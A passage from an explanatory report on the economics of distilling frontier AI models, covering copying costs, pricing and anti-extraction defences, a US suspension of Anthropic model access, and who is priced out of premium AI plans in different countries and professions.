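| Writing, at $40 per million | 20 billion tokens: $0.8 million | 200 billion tokens: $8 million |
| Total | $2.4 million | $24 million |

Agents' attempts can be much longer. The 50-step programming task produces a record of about 265,000 tokens, so having the grader read 10 million such records would cost $21 million, not counting the grader's output.

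Fable 5 cost $10 and $50 when Lambert wrote in August 2026, so 10 million attempts would have cost $3 million and 100 million attempts $30 million. Those totals are under 2% and 16% of MiniMax's 2024 research spending. Lambert's claim is too strong for 10 million attempts and about right for 100 million, if the developer pays list price. Through a reseller charging 90% less, the larger run would cost $2.4 million at today's rates. On flat plans, it would take about 3,000 fully used $200 subscriptions for a month, which would cost $600,000.

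Developers can also buy fewer grades. If software tests and known answers grade nine in ten attempts, the larger run costs $2.4 million even at list price.

Cost alone therefore probably doesn't keep Fable out of reinforcement learning. Lambert's other reason, that grading by a model is messy and adds little, may matter more. The NSA, CISA and FBI list reinforcement learning among the abilities that Moonshot, Alibaba and MiniMax took from American models. They don't say whether any of these companies used an American model as a grader, or how much.

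Some newer training methods depend less on grades. In on-policy distillation, the student writes an attempt and the teacher supplies its probabilities for every token in it, so training can correct the student token by token. Lambert says developers increasingly rely on this method, with several teachers at once. API customers don't normally get these probabilities at any price, so a developer has to run the teacher on its own chips, which it can do only with its own models or with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.

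### Copiers with small budgets

A university group with $20,000 could buy about 83,000 grades at 24 cents each, less than 1% of the smaller run. The same money would buy 50,000 answers of 10,000 tokens each, which is 50 times the number of examples in *s1* but about 4% of the largest OpenThoughts set. The group could copy a narrow skill but not broad ability. For the Olmo team, a $2.4 million grading bill would have been more than five times the $440,000 spent on chip time for all the stages after basic training.

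Price does constrain small copiers, but Anthropic's complaints have not been about them. It has accused four commercial developers and no university. CNAS (2026), an American security think tank, mentions an ordinary use of distillation in which university labs study how models work.

A start-up with a few million dollars that wants to copy a rival's programming model could probably afford a fine-tuning set at list price, but not a long course of grading by that model. List prices might therefore hold it back, unless it bought access through a reseller.

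### Whether a cheaper teacher would do

The argument that high prices deter copying also assumes that distillers need the most expensive teacher. Lambert reports that the teams behind OpenThoughts and Olmo, the leading fully open recipes, struggled greatly to update them to use the strongest models as teachers. The best teacher was often, unexpectedly, a smaller model. For example, Guha and colleagues got better results for OpenThoughts with QwQ-32B, an open-weight model, as the teacher than with the larger and generally stronger DeepSeek-R1.

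Hidden reasoning probably explains part of this. Lambert thinks data without the teacher's reasoning would be very hard to train on, and the companies with the strongest models hide their models' reasoning. All of an open-weight model's reasoning is visible, so a weaker open teacher can supply better training data than a stronger closed one.

*Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, gives scores for student models that DeepSeek made from R1 and open Qwen models. The scores are percentages, and model sizes count only the parameters a model uses for each token.

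| Model | Size | AIME (mathematics) | MATH (easier mathematics) | GPQA (graduate-level science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, the teacher | 37 billion | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| Student | 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Student | 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| Student | 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Student | 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |

Epoch AI estimates that distilling R1 takes around 4 billion tokens. That many output tokens would cost $160,000 at Fable 5.2's rate. With R1, a developer pays only for the chips to run it, and DeepSeek's licence allows distillation. The larger models distilled from R1 scored close to it on the easier tests but fell further behind on graduate-level science, which depends more on knowledge.

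Much stronger open-weight models have followed R1. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how long open-weight models took to match proprietary models' scores. On 3 December 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177. By that measure, a developer that used Kimi instead of a closed American model would have a model about three months behind.

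If Kimi learned some of its abilities from Claude, as the US agencies allege, a developer that distils Kimi gets some of those abilities without paying Anthropic. Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, notes that the leading American developers also distil Chinese open-weight models.

A cheaper alternative also lowers the most a distiller will pay for a premium model's answers. Suppose a premium teacher's answers are worth $19 million to a distiller, while an open-weight teacher's answers are worth $15 million and cost $1 million to produce. The distiller comes out $14 million ahead with the open-weight teacher, so it will pay at most $5 million for the premium one. If it needs 130 billion tokens, the low estimate for MiniMax's campaign, its break-even price is about $38 per million tokens, compared with $146 if it had no alternative. Today's price of $40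 per million tokens would therefore stop it from buying. But it would still get $15 million worth of training data from the open-weight teacher, so the price would do much more to keep it from buying the premium model's answers than to keep it from gaining similar abilities.

These values are invented. MiniMax's quick switch to a new Claude model suggests that distillers care a lot about having the newest teacher. The strongest model is worth most in fields where open-weight models still perform poorly, such as research-level physics. In those fields, a high price could delay copying until an open-weight model catches up.

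### How much distillation matters

The value of protecting a model from distillation depends on how much rivals gain from it, and observers disagree sharply about how much that is. The NSA, CISA and FBI see distillation as the core of the accused companies' work and say it gives them much shorter development times and lower training costs. Anthropic has argued that Chinese developers have come close to American models only because of their talent, their use of loopholes in chip export controls, and large-scale distillation.

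Other analysts think distillation helps Chinese developers but doesn't explain their progress. Fedasiuk attributes the efficiency of DeepSeek's R1 mainly to a change in reinforcement learning, and regards Moonshot's work on groups of cooperating agents as homegrown. He favours stopping covert extraction but expects that doing so would "slow, not stop" Chinese progress. Brookings, an American research institute, points to new methods that Chinese developers have published and American researchers recognise as genuine.

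In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation narrows such a gap several-fold without closing it. It cites Olmo 3, which beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, though other parts of its recipe also contributed. It also cites OpenAI's small models, which are distilled from larger ones and probably have several times fewer parameters, but do only slightly worse on many tests. Human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time. Epoch AI calls its evidence patchy and notes that distilled models may do well on particular benchmarks and worse elsewhere.

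Lambert expects the effect to keep shrinking as reinforcement learning grows. What remains is mostly a starting point in a new field, and it can be replaced with some drawbacks. DeepSeek trained one version of R1 by reinforcement learning alone, with no examples of reasoning from a teacher. The model learned to reason, but its training was less efficient and its output was messier.

Another replacement is to buy worked solutions from companies that hire programmers, doctors and other experts, as American developers do. Interconnected, a technology newsletter, found during a visit to Chinese developers that China has no comparable industry. Independent companies such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax therefore distil because they lack good data, while developers inside large technology firms can use data from the rest of the business. Interconnected argues that a data industry would be fairly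 easy to build, so losing access to American models would be a temporary setback for a few companies. However, Anthropic has accused Alibaba, one of China's largest technology firms, of distilling on a large scale, which suggests that the practice isn't limited to independent companies.

Whether a distilled model can match its teacher is also in dispute. In an April memorandum, the White House said that models distilled without permission fall short of the originals' full performance. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replied that this had been true a few months earlier but was no longer always the case, citing the cybersecurity skills of Z.AI's GLM 5.1.

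Part of the disagreement comes from asking different questions. Distillation could contribute a great deal to Chinese models today even if their developers could replace it within a year. In *“How many months are Chinese models behind” is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) ask how large the gap would be if American companies slowed down. They separate abilities that Chinese developers would have anyway, thanks to their own chips, staff and data, from abilities that depend on the United States, such as those gained through smuggled chips, espionage and distillation. They single out distillation among the latter because it plausibly has a significant influence and they think it is relatively fixable.

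For pricing, the cost of replacing distillation matters more than how much distillation contributes now. No distiller would pay much more for a rival's answers than similar material would cost from experts, an open-weight model or its own reinforcement learning.

### Why one price sorts users badly

A company that can't tell distillers from other customers can try to make them reveal themselves through what they buy. Economists call this screening, and versioning is one form of it.

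A single price per token separates customers only by how much they will pay. Raising it excludes distillers without harming anyone else only if every other customer values the tokens more than distillers do. The table lists MiniMax's break-even price of $146 alongside three invented customers.

| Customer | Most they would pay per million output tokens | At $40 | At $150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student | $45 | buys | leaves |
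| Small software firm | $90 | buys | leaves |
| Distiller | $146 | buys | leaves |
| Law firm | $1,000 | buys | buys |

At $150 the company excludes the distiller but also loses two of its three ordinary customers. A distiller will pay a lot because it can use an answer to improve a model it then sells to thousands of people, whereas a student uses the answer once.

Companies can screen better with features that distillers and other customers value differently. Most customers want the answer and have little use for the full reasoning behind it, while distillers want the reasoning most. Selling only a summary of the reasoning makes the product worse for distillers and hardly affects anyone else. Lambert says distillers have obtained reasoning text anyway, so this works only to the extent that the company can keep the reasoning hidden.

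### Charges that rise with use

Distillers also buy more tokens than most individuals, so a company could charge more per token above some monthly amount. Suppose it charges $40 per million output tokens up to 20 million tokens a month and $400 per million beyond that. A distiller that bought 130 billion tokens in a month through one account would pay about $52 million instead of $5.2 million, while someone who used 10 million would still pay $400.

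The distiller can avoid the surcharge by spreading the purchase over 6,500 accounts, each of which stays at the threshold. With a threshold of *K* tokens, an ordinary price *P*₁ and a higher price *P*₂, each additional account saves:

*K* × (*P*₂ − *P*₁) ÷ 1,000,000

In this example an extra account saves $7,200, so splitting is worthwhile unless each account costs more than that to open and keep. An ordinary API account costs almost nothing to open.

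Distillers already spread their use this thinly. The accounts in the Alibaba campaign averaged about 26 exchanges a day, roughly half as many as one 50-step programming task takes. At Lambert's 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, each account would have used about 8 to 19 million tokens a month and paid no surcharge. A threshold low enough to affect them would also affect programmers who give an agent one long task a day.

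In *Caliber*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe the same difficulty for companies that try to detect distillers by their volume of use. Copying that is spread across many accounts can look like heavy legitimate use, so companies set their detectors cautiously and miss some copiers. Wang and colleagues propose keeping suspicious accounts open but adding noise to the numerical scores they receive, which would harm a wrongly flagged customer less than a ban. The NSA, CISA and FBI similarly advise companies that suspect distillation to alter their responses subtly. A company could in principle charge suspicious accounts more instead, so that a wrongly flagged customer would lose money rather than access or accuracy.

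Charging higher rates for heavier use would also be the opposite of what companies usually do now, which is to give heavy users a discount. The largest ordinary customers bring in the most revenue, and a company that charged them extra would push them towards its rivals.

Smaller allowances on flat plans are better targeted, because they affect only heavy users. Halving the allowance on a $200 Claude plan would double a distiller's effective price from a fortieth of list price to a twentieth, but wouldn't affect a subscriber who uses a tenth of the allowance. To remove the whole discount, Anthropic would have to cut the allowance from about $8,000 of tokens to $200, which would leave heavy users no reason to subscribe. OpenAI tried a much smaller cut and reversed it a month later after complaints.

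Each subscription has its own usage allowance, so a distiller can get around the limit by buying more subscriptions. Each one adds a fee, whereas opening another API account costs nothing, so a rising token charge has no such cost per account. The smaller a plan's allowance, the less usage a distiller gets for each fee.

### Making users pay in computing

An older proposal would require computing time from suspicious users instead of money. Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work*, designed it for image classifiers, which assign a label such as "cat" or "7" to a picture. Before a user can see the label, their computer has to solve a puzzle that gets harder as the user learns more about the model.

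The server first estimates how much each answer reveals. A group of models, each trained on a different part of the company's data, votes on the label. The answer reveals little if they agree and more if they split, in which case the server adds a larger amount to the user's running total. The server then sets a puzzle whose difficulty depends on that total.

The user must find a piece of text that, when added to the server's text and put through a scrambling function, produces a result beginning with *k* zeros in binary. The user can only guess, and needs 2ᵏ guesses on average, so each additional zero doubles the work and seven more zeros multiply it by 128. The server can check a solution with a single calculation.

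Dziedzic and colleagues tested the scheme on four datasets against eight copying methods. The running total grew up to seven times as fast for copiers as for ordinary users. Copiers had to do up to 100 times as much computing, while ordinary users had to do at most about twice as much. The answers were as accurate as before. A copier could try to send queries that looked ordinary, but those queries would reveal less, so it would learn more slowly.

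The scheme would be hard to use for language models. In the tests, ordinary users sent randomly chosen pictures of the usual kind, and copiers stood out because many of their pictures were unusual. A distiller that wants programming ability sends Claude the same sort of hard tasks as a professional programmer. Even with image classifiers, copiers that already had pictures of the right kind needed fewer than 10,000 queries in some cases, while those with only artificial pictures needed 2 million to 20 million. The scheme would give the least extra work to copiers with good prompts.

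The scheme also keeps a separate total for each user, so the company has to know which queries come from the same user. A distiller with 25,000 accounts would start with easy puzzles on every account.

### Query budgets

Libon and colleagues offer a way to compare all these measures. They consider the limits on a copier's requests (its query budget), the limits on its prompts (its data budget), and what the company's interface lets it send and see. Prices, allowances and speed limits act on the query budget, which a copier can enlarge by paying for a higher tier or using more accounts. None of these measures affects the data budget. Hiding the reasoning changes what the copier can see, whatever its budget.

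The query budget also determines whether technical defences work. Using 5,231 school mathematics problems, Libon and colleagues tested a defence that slightly changes the teacher's wording so that a student trained on it performs worse. At the three mildest settings, a copier that could make at least two requests per problem and did some simple data cleaning recovered almost all of the student's lost accuracy, so the defence had in effect doubled the price of a useful answer.

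Ordinary customers paid more too, because the defence made the teacher's answers less accurate and they would have to ask again when one was wrong. When Libon and colleagues gave the copier only as many requests as an ordinary customer would need, the student recovered nearly all its accuracy at the stronger settings. So the defence added about the same cost for both groups, as a price rise would.

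They recommend setting the assumed budget by comparing what a copier could afford with the cost of its next-best alternative, such as training a similar model from scratch. A company that could use Kimi K3.1 Pro instead has a far cheaper alternative than training from scratch.

### Price compared with vetting

Unlike a price, vetting can exclude a rich distiller and admit a poor student. Anthropic's ban on sales to Chinese companies didn't stop distillers. Approving each organisation in advance, as Anthropic does for Mythos 5, makes it riskier for customers to resell access but also excludes almost everyone. Epoch AI expects that distillation would become much harder if the leading companies kept their strongest models for themselves or for selected customers.

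A company can also vet a buyer and negotiate a price for copying. According to CNAS, Apple pays Google for permission to distil Gemini to improve Siri. Google knows who the buyer is and how Apple will use the outputs, so it can charge for the right to copy without raising prices for other customers.

Governments can penalize distillers, which raises their costs without raising prices for honest customers. In July 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, threatened sanctions against Chinese developers that had built their models on theft. Fedasiuk argues that Washington should sanction large-scale fraud but not distillation itself, because every AI developer uses it and a ban would be unenforceable. Penalties raise distillers' expected costs only if investigators can identify the companies behind the accounts.

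On 12 June 2026, three days after Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came out, a US government export order required Anthropic to suspend access to them for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (Anthropic, 2026) says that the company had to disable both models for all customers to be sure of complying. Its other models stayed on sale.

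Copying doesn't seem to have been the reason the US blocked foreign access. The government's letter gave no details, but Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards against misuse. The demonstration Anthropic saw had revealed a few minor security flaws that were already known. Chow (2026), in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*, also reported that officials had found ways to bypass the safeguards.

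The order would have done little against the distillers Anthropic had named. The Alibaba campaign ended on 5 June, four days before Fable 5 was released, so it must have used other Claude models. A distiller could have kept using those models throughout the suspension, while an American hospital or software firm that had begun to rely on Fable 5 lost it overnight.

On 26 June the government let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 again to an approved group of more than 100 companies and some government agencies, according to *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026). Fable 5 had no list of approved customers, and access to it resumed only on 1 July, after the government had lifted the controls on both models. Anthropic explained that it had cut off everyone because it had no time to determine its customers' nationalities. To charge distillers more than other customers, it would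 need to know which accounts belong to the same organisation, which is harder to determine than nationality.

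## Who is priced out

Companies can't easily tell distillers from other customers, so a high price applies to everyone, and most of the people priced out never wanted to copy a model.

Few of these people lose access to AI altogether. Anyone with an internet connection in a country where OpenAI operates can use ChatGPT for free. In June 2026 a free user could send ten messages every five hours before ChatGPT switched to a weaker model, according to New England Public Media's *What do you actually get when you pay for AI?* (2026). In August OpenAI removed the cap on text messages, upgraded the default model and added a "Think" button for harder questions, according to *ChatGPT付费用户5000万多吗？* by the Chinese outlet 数码速览 (2026). A high price therefore usually leaves people with a weaker model or a smaller allowance. People who can't get online can't use either the free or the paid version.

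### How many users pay

In early December 2026, ChatGPT had about 1.2 billion weekly users and more than 100 million paying subscribers, including those on business plans, or roughly one subscriber for every twelve users, according to Faisal (2026), in *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*. In February, it had more than 900 million weekly users, 50 million consumer subscribers and 9 million paying business users, according to OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026). If OpenAI counted business users the same way both times, the paying share rose from about 6.6% to 8.3%.

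Far fewer people pay for the most expensive plans. According to forecasts obtained by The Information, OpenAI expected at the start of 2026 to have 122 million consumer subscribers by the end of the year, about 112 million of them on ChatGPT Go, its $8 plan. It expected the $20 Plus plan to shrink by 80% to about 9 million subscribers. The Pro plan would double but stay below 1% of the total, which is at most 1.2 million people, or one in a thousand of today's weekly users. The December total suggests that OpenAI will fall short of the 122 million.

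According to US card data in Frommer (2026), *Claude is getting consumers to spend real money on AI*, OpenAI had about five times as many paid accounts as Anthropic in March 2026, but the average Anthropic customer spent $63 that month, compared with $22 for the average OpenAI customer. Most new Claude subscribers still chose the $20 plan, according to EMARKETER's *Claude's paid subscriber surge reveals competitive shift in consumer AI*. These findings are compatible, since the average would be $65 if three-quarters of customers paid $20 and a quarter paid $200.

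Many of the people who buy expensive plans are programmers. YipitData's *21.4% of Cursor Subscribers Paid for Claude Max* uses a panel of American email receipts from June 2025 to August 2026. In that panel, 21.4% of subscribers to Cursor, a programming tool, also paid for a $100 or $200 Claude plan, compared with 4.9% of ChatGPT subscribers who used neither Cursor nor GitHub Copilot, a similar tool.

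About half of American adults now use chatbots, and a quarter use them every day, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI* (2026). But *Not quite mAInstream* (Bowley and Wadford, 2026) found that only about 3% of households that bank with Bank of America pay for AI. CBS News' *Here's who is spending money on AI subscriptions* reports a figure of about 2% from another bank, PNC. Some of the other users have access through an employer or a university, and the rest use free versions.

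Households earning more than $125,000 a year are among the largest groups paying for AI in Bank of America's data. Consumer Edge's *AI Goes Mainstream as Adoption Doubles Yet the Income Spread Widens* found that the share of cardholders paying for AI had roughly doubled in a year at every income level, but that the share was higher among richer consumers and the gap had grown.

Many people who don't pay for a chatbot aren't priced out, because they use it for recipes or quick questions and wouldn't subscribe even at $5. Richer people may also subscribe more because their jobs give them more use for AI. These surveys and card records show who pays, but not how many nonsubscribers would use a stronger model if it cost less.

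### Fees compared with incomes

Price is a clearer obstacle where incomes are low. The World Bank classifies countries by gross national income per head, the total income of a country's residents divided by its population. On the 2025 figures, low-income countries have $1,175 or less per head and upper-middle-income countries have at most $14,375, according to Shankar IAS Parliament's *World Bank Income Classification 2026* (2026).

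The table shows the annual price of each plan as a share of average income. The income figures for India, the Philippines and the United States are World Bank estimates for 2024. The Philippine figure comes from Manila Bulletin's *Vietnam overtakes Philippines in national income per capita* (2025).

| Country or group | Income per head | $8 a month | $20 a month | $200 a month | $500 a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
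| United States | about $83,700 | 0.1% | 0.3% | 2.9% | 7.2% |
| Top of the upper-middle-income group | $14,375 | 0.7% | 1.7% | 17% | 42% |
| Philippines | $4,470 | 2.1% | 5.4% | 54% | 134% |
| India | about $2,650 | 3.6% | 9.1% | 91% | 226% |
| Top of the low-income group | $1,175 | 8.2% | 20% | 204% | 511% |

For mobile data, the UN's Broadband Commission has set a target that an entry-level package should cost no more than 2% of income per head. If the same limit applied to AI plans, a monthly fee *F* would be affordable where yearly income per head is at least:

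12 × *F* ÷ 0.02 = 600 × *F*

Keeping a subscription within 2% of income takes an annual income of at least $4,800 for the $8 plan, $12,000 for the $20 plan and $120,000 for the $200 plan. The $200 plan would exceed that limit even in the United States. A basic internet connection matters more to most people than a premium AI plan, so 2% is a strict limit for the expensive plans. It is more reasonable for the $20 plan, which was the cheapest way to subscribe to Claude or ChatGPT until ChatGPT Go arrived.

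Incomes also vary widely within countries. A software developer in Manila may earn several times the national average and use a $200 plan to earn more, while a farm worker earns far less than average. People who need the best model only occasionally can buy tokens through the API instead, where $5 buys a few dozen answers.

Subscribers also need a way to pay. American AI companies usually charge international cards, which many people in poorer countries don't have. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT Go in India in August 2025, it also accepted UPI, an Indian system for instant bank payments, so subscribers didn't need a card. In China, where OpenAI and Anthropic don't sell, people who want their models turn to resellers.

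### People without any access

In the poorest countries, many people can't use even a free chatbot. *Mapping the Artificial Intelligence Divide in Africa* (Agbeyangi and Lukose, 2026) reports that 36% of people in Africa used the internet in 2025, compared with 74% worldwide. In sub-Saharan Africa, 60% of people live within range of a mobile data network but don't use it, because of the cost or because they lack the skills or a suitable phone.

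One gigabyte of mobile data in Africa costs about 5% of monthly income per person, more than twice the UN target. For someone with an income of $1,175 a year, that is about $5 a month, roughly the price of ChatGPT Go in India. Agbeyangi and Lukose add that language models work poorly in many African languages, including Hausa and Amharic, so some people who can get online benefit less from chatbots. Cutting the price of premium plans would not help these people.

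Models that run on the user's own computer need neither a subscription nor an internet connection. In *LLMersion*, Guo, Tang and colleagues (2026) built a language tutor from small open-weight models that fit on a laptop costing about $200, the price of one month of ChatGPT Pro 200. The tutor reads a text aloud, discusses it, listens to the learner speak and corrects their writing. They estimate that its electricity costs about one US cent per hour of study.

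The English tutor has not yet been tested with learners. Its language models have 1 to 3 billion parameters, while Moonshot's Kimi K3 has about a thousand times as many. The tutor could give someone useful practice, but not access to the abilities of the strongest models.

### Students and university researchers

*Blueprint for an AI-Enabled Particle Theory Community* (Fleming, Hackett and colleagues, 2026), written by more than 80 physicists, describes what access to AI models costs in their field. It responds to the Genesis Mission, a US government programme to speed up scientific discovery with AI. Particle theorists study the basic constituents of matter mathematically, so they mostly need AI for reasoning and calculation.

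Fleming and colleagues call access to the best models "affordable but nontrivial" for individuals at present prices, and "a substantial financial burden" for junior researchers. A $200-a-month plan costs $2,400 a year, or 6.7% of a doctoral student's $36,000 income. Fleming and colleagues list the good laptop or workstation that junior researchers need to run agents as a second expense.

Researchers who build their own agents need the API, which Fleming and colleagues say can cost much more than a subscription. They give no amounts, but Willison measured the difference for his own programming work in May 2026. In 30 days he used tokens worth $2,180 at API prices while paying $200 for two subscriptions. Suppose a professor, a postdoctoral researcher and three students each worked as much as he did:

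| How the group pays | Cost per month | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Five $20 subscriptions, with much smaller allowances | $100 | $1,200 |
| Two $100 subscriptions each | $1,000 | $12,000 |
| API at list prices | $10,900 | $130,800 |

A group that wanted to use its own software would therefore pay about eleven times as much as one that used the companies' programs. Fleming and colleagues want grants and institutions to pay for heavier use of agents, because researchers can't be expected to cover it.

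The physicists also say that a cheaper, weaker model would waste a theorist's time with confused answers, because theorists work through chains of hard problems and have to check every answer. They find open-weight models less useful for theoretical physics and put them six months to a year behind. Raschka measured a gap of about three months for the best open-weight model, but by comparing benchmark scores, which may be a poor guide to usefulness in research. Fleming and colleagues accept that cheaper models are good enough for some routine tasks, and want shared tests to establish which ones.

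Theorists are badly placed to share the cost of model access. A particle physics experiment can have around a thousand members and a common budget, while a theory group often has one professor and a few junior researchers. Supercomputing centres grant time for projects with promised results, which doesn't suit a theorist who explores an idea with an agent for days and may find nothing. Fleming and colleagues propose that the theory groups at national laboratories help organise the field to buy model access together. The proposers would benefit from the funding, and they don't say how much the plan would cost.

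Some academics already get access through resellers. Zhang and colleagues traced 187 papers to resellers, though some of the researchers may have been avoiding regional bans rather than high prices. Researchers who use a reseller may also publish results about a model they never used.

### Outside evaluators

People who test models independently of the developers need many answers from the strongest ones. One maximum-effort run of Artificial Analysis's benchmarks cost $5,324 on GPT-6 Astra and $13,129 on Claude Fable 5.1. At those prices, a university group with $20,000 could test each model once and have about $1,500 left.

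A model's results vary from one attempt to the next, so a careful evaluator would repeat the tests. Testing four models three times each would cost about $64,000 if each run cost as much as Astra's, and $158,000 if each cost as much as Fable 5.1's. The cost of reaching a fixed level of performance falls quickly, but this helps evaluators less than other users because they have to test each new model at its full price.

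Safety tests can require even more answers, since the most harmful failures may be rare. If a model misbehaves in a fraction *f* of requests, the chance of seeing at least one failure in *n* requests is:

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

For a 95% chance, an evaluator needs about 3 ÷ *f* requests. If each answer has 10,000 output tokens and costs 40 cents, at the current rate of $40 per million, the bill is:

| How often the model fails | Requests needed | Cost of the outputs |
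|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | $120 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | $1,200 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | $120,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | $1.2 million |

A small group can check for common failures, but not for very rare ones unless it finds prompts that make them more likely. The developer can find rare failures more easily because its customers send it millions of requests and pay for the answers.

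Flat-rate plans don't help evaluators who follow the rules, because OpenAI forbids Pro subscribers from extracting data automatically, which is how evaluators normally collect answers. A distiller who ignores that rule can pay far less per token than those evaluators do.

Evaluators can save money by choosing a lower effort setting or asking fewer questions. But a model tested at low effort may seem less capable than it is, which matters if they are testing whether it could help with something dangerous. They can also accept free credits from the developer, who can then influence which outsiders test its models and how thoroughly.

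### Firms with limited budgets

Individuals can use flat plans, but OpenAI and Anthropic have moved business customers to API prices. At those prices, a firm with 20 programmers who each used as many tokens as Willison would pay about $43,600 a month, compared with $4,000 if each had the same two subscriptions he has.

Some firms have moved work to cheaper models. Sataua (2026) writes in *Businesses are experimenting with cheaper Chinese AI models* that the start-up Lindy reportedly dropped Anthropic's tools in favour of DeepSeek's V4 models. Airbnb and Siemens were also trying Chinese models to save money. Andy Fang, a co-founder of the delivery company DoorDash, said that a Moonshot model was better and cheaper than the alternative.

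Airbnb, Siemens and DoorDash could afford the American models, so their choices are ordinary cost-cutting. Lindy is closer to being priced out, though it may have found that DeepSeek's models did the job just as well. Price affected which model each company used, but none of them had to stop using AI.

Yasir Atalan, a researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, told Sataua that he didn't see a wholesale move to Chinese models. He thought it plausible that a company would use an open model for one task and Claude for another. A firm that does this needs the expensive model only for its hardest tasks, so its bill can fall a lot even if list prices stay the same.

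Running an open model on the firm's own machines also keeps its data private, but Atalan estimated that the equipment would cost around $30,000. Ignoring electricity and maintenance, a firm with one programmer like Willison would take 14 months to recover that sum from its API savings, and a firm with five would take less than three months. A very small firm may therefore find the cheaper model too expensive to host and have to pay for access through another company's API. Snehal Antani, who runs the security company Horizon3.ai, warned that start-ups using Chinese models could expose their code and their customers' data to foreign surveillance.

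### Cheaper plans, student licences and credits

OpenAI's main response to low incomes is ChatGPT Go. It launched the plan in India, where it costs around $5 a month, and by January 2026 had extended it to 170 more countries, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Go, now available worldwide* (2026). Go costs $8 a month in the United States, and OpenAI adjusts the price to local conditions in some markets. At $5 a month, a year of Go costs about 2.3% of average income in India, close to the UN's affordability limit for mobile data. In November 2025 OpenAI began offering new Indian subscribers a free year. Google sells a similar plan, AI Plus, for $7.99 a month in the United States, according to PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Leads Consumer AI Use as OpenAI Pushes New Paid Tiers*.

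Go lowered the price of a weaker model. When the plan launched worldwide, it gave subscribers unlimited use of GPT-5.2 Instant, a fast model. OpenAI offered the $20 Plus plan for work that needed its reasoning model, GPT-5.2 Thinking, and full access to GPT-5.2 Pro required the $200 plan. OpenAI announced local pricing only for Go, so someone in Manila who wanted the strongest model would have had to pay as much as someone in New York.

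A cheap plan can reduce the number of people on a stronger one. OpenAI forecast an 80% fall in Plus subscribers, which implies that about 36 million people would leave that plan, mostly for Go. Those who switched to Go would save $12 a month but lose some access to the reasoning models. In August, OpenAI added a "Think" button to the free version that restored part of that access, but only for its default model.

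Cheaper plans may also come with advertisements. OpenAI began testing them on its free and Go plans in the United States in early 2026, but not on plans costing $20 or more. One subscriber told New England Public Media that she worried companies would bias their models towards advertisers, and that she used a paid, ad-free service to research products. OpenAI has promised that advertisements won't influence ChatGPT's answers.

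Universities and governments can get much lower prices by buying for everyone. In 2025 the California State University system agreed to pay OpenAI about $17 million for 18 months of ChatGPT Edu, a version for universities, for some 460,000 students and 63,000 staff. That is less than $2 a month per person. The same year, Estonia announced a national arrangement with OpenAI for its upper-secondary students. OpenAI can charge so little because most people covered by such a licence use it lightly. The licence covers the chat product, so a student who wants to build an agent still has to pay for API use.

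Companies also give researchers API credits. In 2025 OpenAI offered researchers up to $1,000, and Anthropic offered scientists up to $20,000 over six months. OpenAI's maximum would cover less than a fifth of one run of Artificial Analysis's tests on GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic's would pay for nine months of API use by one person working as much as Willison did. Anthropic has given much larger amounts to organisations it has vetted, such as those using Mythos Preview. Outside researchers usually have to apply for credits too, so those who can't afford the price have to pass a form of vetting instead.

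Companies also decide which new products to include in the free version. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told New England Public Media in June that OpenAI would probably always offer a free chatbot, but he didn't promise a free version of its successor. He expected the successor to be an assistant that does things for users while they are away from the screen, and said it might cost too much to run to be free. In December OpenAI released Dots, an always-on agent, to paying users worldwide.

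## What the excluded lose, and for how long

Most people excluded by high prices can still use a chatbot, but with a weaker model or a smaller usage allowance. That may not matter to someone who wants a recipe, but it may matter a lot to someone whose opponent in a negotiation has the better model. The loss also changes over time, because companies sell last year's best performance much more cheaply this year.

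### Agentic inequality

*Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2025) defines its title term as the differences in power and outcomes that may arise between people depending on whether they have AI agents, how good those agents are, and how many they have.

Availability means whether a person can use an agent at all. A company has to offer one in their country, the law has to allow it, and the person needs an internet connection, enough money and knowledge of a language the agent handles well.

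An agent's quality covers how well it reasons, how fast and reliably it works, which other programs and databases it can use, and how it tends to behave. An aggressive agent might bargain well but handle customer complaints badly.

Quantity is the number of agents a person can run. Someone with twenty agents can try twenty approaches to a problem at once.

Free plans keep availability high among people who are online, so price mostly affects quality and quantity. Extra quantity can sometimes make up for lower quality. Suppose a cheap model solves a problem in 60% of its attempts, the attempts are independent, and the user can recognise a correct answer. The chance that at least one of four attempts succeeds is:

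1 − 0.4⁴ = 97%

GPT-6.2 Sol, OpenAI's mid-priced model, costs a quarter as much per token as GPT-6.2 Astra, so four attempts on Sol would cost about as much as one on Astra if all were the same length. The extra attempts don't help if Sol can't solve the problem or the user can't tell which answer is right. Sharp and colleagues cite research showing that very similar agents increasingly repeat each other's work.

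In one paper, researchers argue that AI agents differ from earlier technology in two ways. Running many agents is more like directing a workforce than owning a better tool, and agents can compete directly with each other on their users' behalf. But agents could also reduce inequality by doing work that used to require an expensive expert. The paper is mostly argument, and it lists the gap between free and premium agents on the same tasks as one of the things researchers still need to measure.

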